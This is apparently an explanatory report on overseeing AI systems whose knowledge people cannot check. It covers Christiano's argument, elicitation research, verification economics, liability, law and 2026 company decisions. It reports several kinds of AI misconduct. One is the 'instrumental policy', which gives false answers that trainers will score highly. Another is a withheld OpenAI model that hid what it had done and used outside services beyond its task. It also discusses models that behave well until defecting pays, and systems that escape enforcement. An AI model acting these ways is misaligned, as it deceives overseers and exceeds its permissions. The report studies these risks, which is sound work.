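Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps didn't rise. The study provides good evidence that human work slows production, but no evidence that reviewers rejected good software because they couldn't check it.

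### Isolating the cost of uncheckable knowledge

None of these studies separates the effect of knowledge that reviewers couldn't check from the effects of delay and human error. An experiment could do this by varying whether reviewers see the reasons for a recommendation.

Researchers could measure the effect of reviewers being unable to check an AI system's recommendations by using past cases with known outcomes, such as whether a pump failed after an engineer decided not to replace it. They would choose recommendations whose reasons an engineer can confirm, then show those reasons to a random half of the reviewers. All reviewers would have as much time as they wanted, which removes the effect of delay. Both groups would make ordinary mistakes, so the difference between their results would come from whether they could check the reasons.

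If reviewers who see the reasons reject 10 out of 100 correct recommendations, and reviewers who don't see them reject 35, then being unable to check the reasons leads reviewers to reject 25 more correct recommendations. The researchers would also have to count the harmful recommendations that each group stops, because a reviewer who rejects whatever she can't confirm will reject many of those too.

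This would measure the loss when reasons are missing, but not how often a capable system has no reasons that people can confirm. To estimate that, researchers could give a panel of experts unlimited time, AI assistants and any test they ask for, then count the correct recommendations the panel still can't confirm. If these make up 5% of all correct recommendations, and reviewers reject an extra quarter of them, requiring approval loses about 1.25% of the system's good decisions. At 40%, the loss is 10%.

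Another group of reviewers could see the system's track record instead of its reasons. If they approved nearly as many good recommendations and stopped nearly as many harmful ones as the reviewers who saw the reasons, an organization could keep human approval and still use most of the knowledge its reviewers can't confirm.

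## Whether overseers can be given the missing knowledge

If overseers could learn what an AI system knows, they could approve the actions that depend on it, and a rival would gain nothing by operating without oversight. Christiano hoped to achieve this by training a model on questions people can check, then getting it to use the same machinery to report the inaccessible information it had learned. The reports would have to be true, and producing them would have to take few enough resources that the rival didn't pull ahead in the meantime.

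### Three models of Alice

Christiano explains the main obstacle by comparing three models. M, from his main example, predicts what Alice will say next but can't put its picture of her thoughts into words. M\*, the model people want, has everything M has, plus machinery that turns that picture into honest answers to questions like "Is Alice happy?"

Trainers can easily distinguish M from M\* by rewarding correct answers to the questions they can check and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M fails on the questions they can't check because it has no mechanism for making up a story about Alice's feelings.

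The *instrumental policy* passes this test as well as M\* does. It answers every question with whatever it predicts the trainers will score highest. In effect, it replaces "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer about Alice's happiness will the trainers like best?" The trainers' scores determine the right answer to the second question, so people can check it, and M therefore already has what it needs to answer it.

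Suppose the trainers ask 1,000 questions, 800 about what Alice will say and 200 about how she feels. They give a point for each correct answer to the 800 and each believable answer to the 200. M\* answers everything truthfully, but the trainers don't believe ten of its answers about her feelings because they sound odd, such as that Alice was relieved at her sister's funeral. M\* scores 990. The instrumental policy also gets the 800 right, because the trainers would catch a mistake, and it gives believable answers to all 200 of the others. It scores 1,000, so training favors the model that gave ten false answers.

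More careful trainers might believe the ten odd truths, and both models would then score 1,000. But training may still produce the instrumental policy if it tends to find simple models first. M\* needs a translator for Alice's inner life, while the instrumental policy needs only M and an instruction to give the highest-scoring answer. A weak model would follow that instruction badly because it would have too little information about its trainers to predict what they will believe. Christiano expects this protection to disappear by the time models reach human level.

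Trainers could prefer models that use little computation over models that are simple to describe. Training might then select an honest model, since it doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction. Christiano thought this would make models less competitive, because the preference for simple models is useful. He was a bit more hopeful about using each model to help check its slightly more capable successor, but didn't know how to make that work.

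The argument depends on the translator being complicated. A language model is trained on millions of pages in which people describe being happy, so it may already represent happiness in a form close to the human idea, and a short translation might be enough. A pattern in card payments that nobody has named is much less likely to have a short translation. Christiano didn't estimate the length of either translation.

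### What amplification leaves out

Amplification narrows the gap between overseer and model in speed, size and experience. But Christiano doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment on its own, because he expected that some knowledge would never reach the overseer through either method.

Training finds a model's intuitions by searching for whatever fits past cases, and often that fit is their only justification. A team of assistants reasons about a question part by part, so if none of the parts produces the intuition, the team's answer won't reflect it, and neither will the model that learns from the team. The team can study the same past cases, but Christiano saw no guarantee that its explicit reasoning would find everything the search had found.

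The team could also reason that actions like this one have worked before. Christiano thought overseers couldn't do without this reasoning, but it brings back the danger that oversight is meant to remove. Dai gave the example of someone who tries many defenses against network attacks and has an imperfect detector. One defense happens to stop the detector from registering attacks. The person then sees no attacks on record and uses that defense more often. A team that trusts track records can make the same mistake, but if it ignores them, it has to reject every good defense it can't explain.

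Christiano still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to develop further, and he knew of no approach that did better on inaccessible information.

### An overseer that costs ten times as much

An overseer who knows everything the model knows may still be too expensive. Dai asked Christiano why this expense wouldn't make his scheme uncompetitive, since other developers could train on an easily measured reward such as a sales figure. Christiano answered that an overseer that costs ten times as much as the model is acceptable if it judges fewer than a tenth of the actions. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

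Suppose a model takes ten million actions during training, at a cent each, for a total of $100,000. If each judgment costs ten cents, judging every action would add $1 million, while judging one in a hundred would add only $10,000. But the model would then have to learn almost as much from 100,000 judgments as it would from ten million. Dai asked whether Christiano expected such training to be competitive.

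Dai also raised a harder problem, which affects the model after training. A model trained on a simple reward might learn to represent that reward accurately and search for actions that score well. A model trained by a resource-intensive overseer would instead need a rough copy of the overseer's judgment, which would use up some of the model's capacity and make each possible action slower to test.

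Suppose one plan in 500 is excellent, and the model can use 1,000 units of computation on a decision. If testing a plan against the simple reward takes 1 unit, the model can test 1,000 plans and has about an 86% chance of finding an excellent one. If testing a plan against the copied judgment takes 5 units, it can test only 200, and the chance falls to 33%.

The difference nearly disappears when most of the work goes into predicting what a plan will do. To judge a factory design, both models must first predict how the factory will run. If that prediction takes 100 units of work, and the judgment takes 1 unit for one model and 5 for the other, the totals are 101 and 105 units per plan, and the second model tests only about 4% fewer plans. An overseer who adds work to each judgment is therefore a greater handicap in quick, simple decisions than in the large ones where people most want oversight.

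### Judging hypotheses instead of answers

About a month after publishing his argument, Christiano proposed a method that he thought might solve the problem of inaccessible information. In 2021, Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simpler version called *imitative generalization*, in which people judge hypotheses about the world instead of a model's answers.

Let *z* be a hypothesis written in a form people can read, and let the past cases be questions *x* with known answers *y*. A computer searches for the *z* with the highest value of

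log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Prior(*z*) is how plausible people find the hypothesis *z* before they see the cases. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how likely they think *y* is to be the right answer to question *x* if *z* is true. People make a sample of these judgments, and models learn to imitate them so that the search doesn't have to wait for a person. People then use the winning hypothesis to answer a sample of new questions, and a final model learns to imitate those answers.

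Anything the computer learns from the data has to be written in *z*, where people can read it. The final model only has to imitate how people answer the kind of question they answered in the sample. A hypothesis that merely sounds good to people won't be chosen, because it also has to predict the known answers.

Barnes's example is a set of dog photos with the breeds labeled. Every husky in the set happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the new photos are on grass. The people involved know what dogs are but have never heard of huskies. Suppose there are 100 labeled photos, and people's judgments lead to these scores, using logarithms to base 10:

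| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like | 1 in 100 | 99% | −2.4 |
| Huskies are photos with white in the bottom half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | −6.4 |
| Huskies have no distinguishing features | 1 in 10 | 50% | −31.1 |

The photos rule out the last hypothesis but don't distinguish between the other two. An ordinary network might learn to detect white pixels and then fail when the background is grass. Here, people use their sense of what a breed is to choose between those two hypotheses, and they also learn what a husky looks like.

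An ordinary network still has several advantages. It can learn to tell two similar terriers apart by slight differences that nobody can describe, while people following a written guide have to look for features they can name. Barnes acknowledged that following a guide may not be competitive with unconscious pattern recognition. Training the network directly is also likely to be easier than searching through long texts for a good hypothesis. In the simple version, people using the guide would also give worse answers than someone who had practiced on the data for years.

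Christiano proposed fixing that last weakness by letting *z* grow to the size of a library. AI systems could debate what the library implies about a question, and people would read only the passages the debaters cite. Barnes considered making *z* a neural network with a written label on each part, such as "detects pointy ears". People would then have to spot false labels. For example, if a part labeled "husky" responds to snow whether or not the photo contains ears or a tail, the label is probably wrong. But nobody knows how to label a large network so that people can use everything it has learned. Christiano later commented that a competitive *z* would probably have to look much like the network's own parameters, a mass of numbers that people can't read.

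The scoring rule can also select a hypothesis that people can apply but don't understand. Suppose a formula combines forty measurements from a pump in a way that has no known meaning, and people think it has only one chance in a trillion of being right. If the formula gives each recorded outcome a probability of 80%, and a rival that people were sure of gives it 70%, the formula gains about 0.058 points on the rival per case. After 207 cases, its gain exceeds the 12 points it lost for being implausible. People can then use the formula with a calculator, so they are at no disadvantage to a competitor that uses it, but they are relying on its track record.

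A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanation of Christiano's proposal, considers what happens if the readable hypothesis leaves out information available to the model. One way to stay safe is to keep that gap smaller than the available safety margins. The other is to get elicitation to work and let the model act only on what people can read. This restriction would bring back the competitive disadvantage, and its size would depend on what the hypothesis leaves out.

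### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have taught people some of the hidden knowledge in AI systems. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

The researchers took positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in each with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for candidate concepts, which were patterns at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected lines at every step.

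The researchers tested whether each concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then testing that version on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the patterns fitted human games too well to count as new. At those rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would remain. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the result doesn't mean that people could learn only 2% of what AlphaZero knows.

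Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

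Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the enemy king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

The sample is tiny, and all four players had the same training. Some of the gain may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though players this strong look for unusual moves anyway. The transfer also took a lot of work. Some of the best players in the world analyzed 36 to 48 difficult positions each to learn a few ideas, and afterward they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

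An overseer has an easier task than these players, because an overseer only has to recognize a good plan when the system proposes it. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas clever after seeing them. But the experiment included no bad plans for the players to reject, so it is a better test of learning than of oversight.

### Naming what an algorithm sees in a face

Most businesses don't have world champions to train. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) had ordinary people recruited online put an algorithm's knowledge into words. The algorithm predicted, from a defendant's mug shot alone, whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. It accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Race, age, skin color and the facial features that psychologists had already studied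 explained little of its success.

Two real faces differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal what the algorithm responds to. The economists therefore altered mug shots by computer to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while changing as little else as possible. Participants saw the resulting pairs and guessed which face the algorithm gave the higher chance of jail. They learned after each guess whether they were right, and they earned money for correct answers. Their accuracy started slightly above the 50% expected by chance and quickly rose to nearly 70%.

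When the economists asked what the difference was, many participants described the same feature, which the economists called "well-groomed". Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings matched the algorithm's predictions. The economists repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and participants named a second feature, "heavy-faced".

Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter. They also freed heavier-faced defendants more often, by 7 points. Both gaps were larger than the 4.8-point difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. People who worked in the criminal justice system had not known about either pattern.

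This method has a safeguard that the chess study lacked, because the people who checked the name were different from those who proposed it. But grooming explained only a fraction of what the algorithm had found, and the study doesn't establish that either feature causes judges to jail people. Participants who reach 70% accuracy still get three pairs in ten wrong. A competitor who used the algorithm directly could use all of its predictive power immediately, while the careful organization would still be naming features one at a time.

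In both studies, researchers used a system's behavior or internal numbers to work out what it knew. They never rewarded either system for a convincing explanation, so neither had an incentive to adopt the instrumental policy. The results show that people can learn some machine knowledge, but the studies didn't test whether a system trained to explain itself would tell the truth.

### Eliciting answers without human labels

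Elicitation would be much cheaper if a model could label its own training data correctly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method in which no person marks any answer right or wrong. The computer looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the model, and scores each possible set by

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between them. The search usually starts with eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises.

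In an example with four claims, two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same opposing comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The contradiction rule requires one claim in each pair to be true. It still allows labels that favor honesty over lying and cheating over correct code, but then the labels for one pair don't help the model predict the labels for the other. Labels that favor both honesty and correct code do help, and they also match the model's understanding of the word "harmless".

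Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

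The outside labels were known correct answers, except in the third row, where they came from individual human judges. The last row matters most for overseers, because people were right only about 60% of the time on that task. The method got the model to use an ability that people lack, without help from anyone who has it.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with the company's own human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and programming. If this kind of elicitation were reliable, companies would want it for its performance and low cost, and honest reports would not put them at a competitive disadvantage.

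The method finds only ideas that are already prominent in the model. In one test, the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun but didn't give the model this definition, and the method did no better than chance. That failure is harmless, since no one could have guessed the rule. The method would be dangerous if the most prominent idea only resembled truth, such as what people believe.

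In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind. They tested several methods, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less computation. Some methods read a model's internal numbers, and others trained on easy questions in the hope that the result would carry over to hard ones.

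In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

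The methods also had trouble with rare events. The researchers gave them sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and then tested whether they could rank malicious sequences above safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only one method, which was trained on separate easy questions, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a large model and 0.67 with a small one. A company looking for rare fraud would face the same problem, because almost all its records would be legitimate. Most methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic.

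Some of these tests were artificial, and the models were small by 2026 standards. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, so elicitation might work less well on a capable system than these results suggest. They could measure the failures only because they knew the right answers. An overseer who uses elicitation to learn things nobody can check may not find out that it has failed until something goes badly wrong.

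### Errors that survive review

Overseers might try to solve this problem by having AI systems research oversight, including better ways of extracting what models know. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

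Their main reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers can see 80 of them. If training removes 95% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 4 visible and 20 hidden errors remain. Reviewers then catch about 17% of the remaining errors, down from 80% before training.

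The reports in this example have improved, since they contain 24 errors instead of 100 and no more hidden ones than before. But reviewers who find only 4 errors where they used to find 80 may trust the work far more and check it less. AI systems can also write much faster than people, and ten times as many reports of this quality would contain 200 hidden errors.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An AI researcher might store a test for deceptive behavior in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily correct this but might never check the file name. AI systems may also make arguments that rely on concepts people don't have, and reviewers couldn't find the errors in those arguments even if they knew where to look.

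Combining many reports doesn't necessarily help, because AI systems with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system is dangerous and each of ten reports has a 50% chance of missing the danger. If the reports are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all miss the danger when it is, that chance rises to about 10%.

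This argument is weaker for the systems in the grandmaster and mug shot examples, because human approval played no part in their training. It applies fully to a system rewarded for explanations its overseers accept. Developers can avoid this pressure to win approval by using elicitation only after training, but they then give up a direct way to improve the explanations. In alignment research, they also can't count on later experience to reveal a mistake, because they may not notice it until they have deployed a dangerous system.

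Bowkis and colleagues describe their case as a set of open problems and suggest ways to measure how serious it is. Researchers could choose questions that only experts can answer, then test whether AI help lets non-experts judge the answers correctly. They could also have one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, also using AI, tries to find them.

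## Whether buyers, laboratories and governments would penalize uncheckable systems

An overseer who can't learn what an AI system knows has to refuse some good actions, and a rival who takes those actions gains an advantage. Christiano's fourth premise is that competition then shifts resources to the systems that act on uncheckable knowledge. Large enough penalties for acting without a check could prevent that shift. Buyers could pay less for unchecked work, courts and insurers could charge for its failures, and governments could forbid some of it. In the earlier betting example, a charge of about 6% of capital per bet canceled a large advantage in information, and a charge of about 0.4% canceled a small one.

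### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to have an AI system do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. They number tasks from 0 to 1 by difficulty and write the cost to automate task *i* as

c_A(*i*) = *i* / K

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems. As K grows, the cost falls for every task. The cost to verify the result is

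c_H(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / S

Here *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is the time before anyone finds out whether the result was good, and S is the experience of the people who check. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. An investor might need only an hour to approve the deal but is responsible for it for all those years, and that responsibility is part of the cost in the model. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee the outcome.

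In the model, a company automates a task when an AI system can do it for less than the wage. It has the result checked only if the check costs less than B, the most it will spend on safety for that task. The dangerous tasks are those that cost less than the wage to automate but more than B to check.

In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks, AI systems can do 30 for less than a person would charge, and people can afford to check 50, including 25 of the 30. Companies then automate the other five without a check. Some years later, AI systems can do 90 tasks. People can still check only 50, including 45 of the 90, so companies automate the other 45 without a check.

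Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that AI systems can do minus the share that people can check. In this example, it rises from −20 to +40 percentage points. They acknowledge that the gap can be negative even when some unchecked work is already going on, because the share that people can check includes tasks that AI systems can't yet do.

The cost of checking may also rise. People gain the experience they need for checking by doing routine work or by practicing in simulations, and they lose it over time. If they lose a fraction *d* each year, experience settles at

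S = (routine work + simulated practice) / *d*

If automation halves the routine work and nobody pays for practice, experience eventually halves too, and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This finding fits the first step of the argument, but the research didn't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking. The remaining experts also produce training data each time they correct an AI system, which lowers the cost of automating their work.

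### Two conclusions that pull in opposite directions

The first conclusion supports Christiano's premise. A company that deploys unchecked AI systems keeps the savings, while much of the harm falls on other people or appears years later, so deploying them is rational for the company even when it is bad for society as a whole. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) gives speed and volume as examples of visible measures that such systems would satisfy.

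The second conclusion is that profits move to companies that can verify and insure results. When anyone can buy AI labor for little more than the price of computing power, doing the work no longer sets a company apart, but buyers will pay extra for someone who guarantees the result. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that Catalini calls this "liability as a service".

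Whether buyers would penalize uncheckable systems depends on what buyers can see. Suppose a service is worth $100 to a buyer, but a failure costs the buyer $400. A careful provider spends $70 per job, including checks, and fails 1% of the time. A careless one spends $40 and fails 11% of the time. After allowing for failures, the careful service is worth $96 on average and the careless one $56.

If buyers can't tell careful providers from careless ones, and half the providers are careful, buyers will pay up to $76 a job. A careful provider then makes a profit of at most $6 a job, and a careless one $36. As careful providers leave, the price falls toward $56, which doesn't cover the cost of careful work. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

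The careful provider earns more than the careless one once both promise to pay for failures. Buyers will then pay $100 to either, while the promise raises the careful provider's costs from $70 to $74 and the careless one's from $40 to $84. Neither the buyer nor a regulator has to inspect anything, provided that failures are easy to recognize and providers can pay.

But the guarantee rewards reliability, not checkability. Suppose a third provider uses an AI system that nobody can check, spends $40 a job, and fails on 0.5% of jobs. Its guarantee costs $2 a job, so it earns $58 a job, more than either of the other providers. Buyers who care only about visible results have no reason to penalize a reliable system for being uncheckable.

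### What the model leaves out

In the model's equations, AI work that nobody verifies adds nothing to real output, even if the system is perfectly aligned. A correct diagnosis, for example, adds nothing unless a doctor has confirmed it. Christiano's argument, by contrast, is about unchecked knowledge that leads to better results. The model therefore helps explain why companies would deploy systems that only look productive, but economists can't use it to estimate what an accurate uncheckable system is worth to its owner.

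The gap widens in the model because Catalini and colleagues assume that computing power keeps growing while human experience does not. But checking doesn't always depend on human experience. In mathematics, AI systems now write the certificates that let a simple program check their proofs, so finding and checking an answer both take less work than before. The paper allows for this by describing some tasks, including proofs and protein folding, as easy to verify. How fast the gap widens depends on how many valuable tasks are easy to verify.

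The effect of experience is uncertain even within the paper. In one extension, an expert's pay rises faster than their experience, so more experienced checkers make each check more expensive, which is the reverse of the main model.

Another assumption is that AI systems make poor checkers of other AI systems because they share the same blind spots. In the model, checking with AI lowers the measured cost but makes alignment decay much faster. The assumption is plausible for two copies of the same system but too pessimistic as a general rule, since small verifier models in experiments by Kirchner and colleagues helped make a larger model's solutions easier for people to check.

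The paper doesn't calibrate the model to data. Nobody has estimated how much companies would pay for a check, how fast experience is disappearing, or how much harm follows from a given amount of unchecked work. The equations show how these quantities could interact, but not when the result would come or whether it would be a small loss or a disaster.

### Liability as a charge

Catalini and colleagues also work out how much a company would spend on checks if it had to pay for harm. It chooses the budget B that minimizes

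C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − *s*(B))L

C(B) is the money spent on checks, L is the amount of AI labor, *s*(B) is the share of that labor that people can verify, and τ is how well aligned the systems are, from 0 to 1. ℓ is the price the company pays for each unit of harm. If ℓ is zero, the second part of the formula disappears and the company saves the most by checking as little as it can. A higher ℓ makes more checking worthwhile, and so does more AI labor, because there is more at risk.

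Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance for delivery trucks, and one unchecked schedule in 50 leads to a breakdown that costs other road users $1,000. The average harm is $20 per schedule, and a check that would prevent the breakdowns costs $12 per schedule. A company that has to pay for all the harm will buy the check. If courts make it pay for only a quarter, an unchecked schedule costs it $5 on average, and a competitor that checks spends $7 more per schedule. Checking saves the company money only if it has to pay for more than 60% of the harm.

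Some recommendations cannot be checked at any price, so a company must either act on them or ignore them. If acting on one adds $30 of profit and causes $20 of harm on average, a company that pays for all the harm will still act and keep $10. Liability stops uncheckable actions that do more harm than good, but it preserves the advantage of taking the others. That is a good outcome if people can measure the harm.

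Liability fails when nobody traces the harm to the company, or when the harm is more than the company can pay. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion. If its AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own average loss is at most $10 million. Liability is also no use against the danger that concerned Christiano most, because a court can't recover resources from an AI system that already controls them and the people who would enforce the judgment.

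To cover losses larger than a company could pay, Catalini and colleagues propose that companies post financial guarantees, for example through compulsory insurance, in proportion to the scale and potential harm of their AI systems. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of systems close to human-level general ability.

### Insurance and short track records

An insurer could add a charge that falls mainly on uncheckable systems. If an engineer can examine how a system reaches its decisions, the insurer has some evidence about failures that haven't happened yet. Otherwise, the insurer has to rely on the system's track record.

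After 10,000 jobs without a failure, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If a failure costs $10 million, a premium based on that limit is $3,000 per job, even if the true rate is far lower. After a million jobs without a failure, the same calculation gives $30.

This charge would shrink as a system built up a record, so it would slow new uncheckable systems more than established ones. It would also favor large companies, which would reach a million jobs sooner. Catalini and colleagues expect the best human checkers to gather in a few companies with enough capital to guarantee results, while everyone else sells work without a guarantee.

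The calculation assumes that past jobs are a fair sample of future ones. That assumption fails if a system behaves well until it has more to gain by behaving badly. Copies of the same system can also fail together. An insurer that covers 1,000 houses in different cities rarely has to pay for many fires at once, but if 1,000 companies use the same AI system, one flaw could produce 1,000 claims in a day.

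Insurers need records before they can set premiums. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard incident reports and logs of what AI systems did. These rules would help with failures that people recognize, but if an AI system steers a company toward slightly worse contracts for ten years, there may be no incident to report.

### What the law requires of human overseers

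Regulators can demand oversight before any harm occurs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

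These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and elevators.

Article 14 doesn't generally require an overseer to verify each recommendation. A bank's loan officer may know how accurate a system is, what its scores mean and how to overrule it, without knowing why it rejected a bakery's application. The law would then allow the bank to use a pattern that nobody can explain, although other rules may give the applicant a right to an explanation. Article 14 is stricter with systems that act too fast for anyone to step in, or whose limits nobody understands.

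The studies of bail judges and hiring managers showed that people who can overrule a system don't necessarily know when they should. A company could comply with Article 14 by giving a well-trained employee a stop button and still have no way to tell a good uncheckable plan from a bad one.

Laws also affect what AI developers disclose. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Publishing such a document costs little compared with training a model, so it is weak evidence that a company would give up performance.

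### What AI companies gave up in 2026

The clearest case of a company giving up a planned release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to appear in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

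OpenAI shelved its newest model, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions closely enough, hid what it had or hadn't done, and used outside services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described these problems to the press, and the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

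So OpenAI was willing to withhold what was probably a more capable product in a very competitive market. But it may have lost only several weeks of sales, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers dislike software that deceives them and opens their accounts without permission.

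The tests found the problem, so OpenAI's decision shows that a company may reject a system after detecting bad behavior, but not what a company would do with a system that passes every test, earns more money, and acts for reasons nobody can follow. A company can also withhold a model from customers and still use it for its own research.

In August, OpenAI paused part of its training, putting off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test of its hacking abilities. A pause in training can delay every later model, so it may be a larger sacrifice than canceling a release. But this pause followed a visible incident, and OpenAI was preparing to continue.

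Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A company that trained its models this way would accept some unfinished work in exchange for control. Microsoft had not yet made that tradeoff, because it had not used the draft in training. It planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

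The draft rule also covers only part of the problem. A model that picks suppliers can obey every spending limit, use only permitted accounts, and accept shutdown at any moment, but still choose a supplier because of a pattern that no manager can verify.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A shared limit disadvantages each company less than stopping alone, because its rivals stop too. The proposal is therefore evidence that OpenAI's leaders might accept slower progress if others did, but not that they would accept it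 while others went ahead.

They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

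A company that reached a limit on text prediction could still make its model more useful by rewarding it for results, which teaches a model to use whatever works, including knowledge no overseer can check. But the limit might also slow the growth of reasoning that models don't write down, so the combined effect on oversight could go either way.

Anthropic gave up little by publishing the figures and offering to collaborate. In the exchange, two leading rivals showed they were willing to discuss a common limit, but neither had yet held back a model because of one.

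### What an inspector could observe

One option Christiano named is to ensure that nobody acts on uncheckable knowledge, which would remove the competitive disadvantage altogether. Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a rule, because they can't tell from a decision what knowledge went into it. Suppose an AI system recommends replacing a pump because of a pattern that no engineer understands. If the rule demands a checkable reason, the company can reply that the pump is twelve years old, which is true and which many engineers would accept as a reason.

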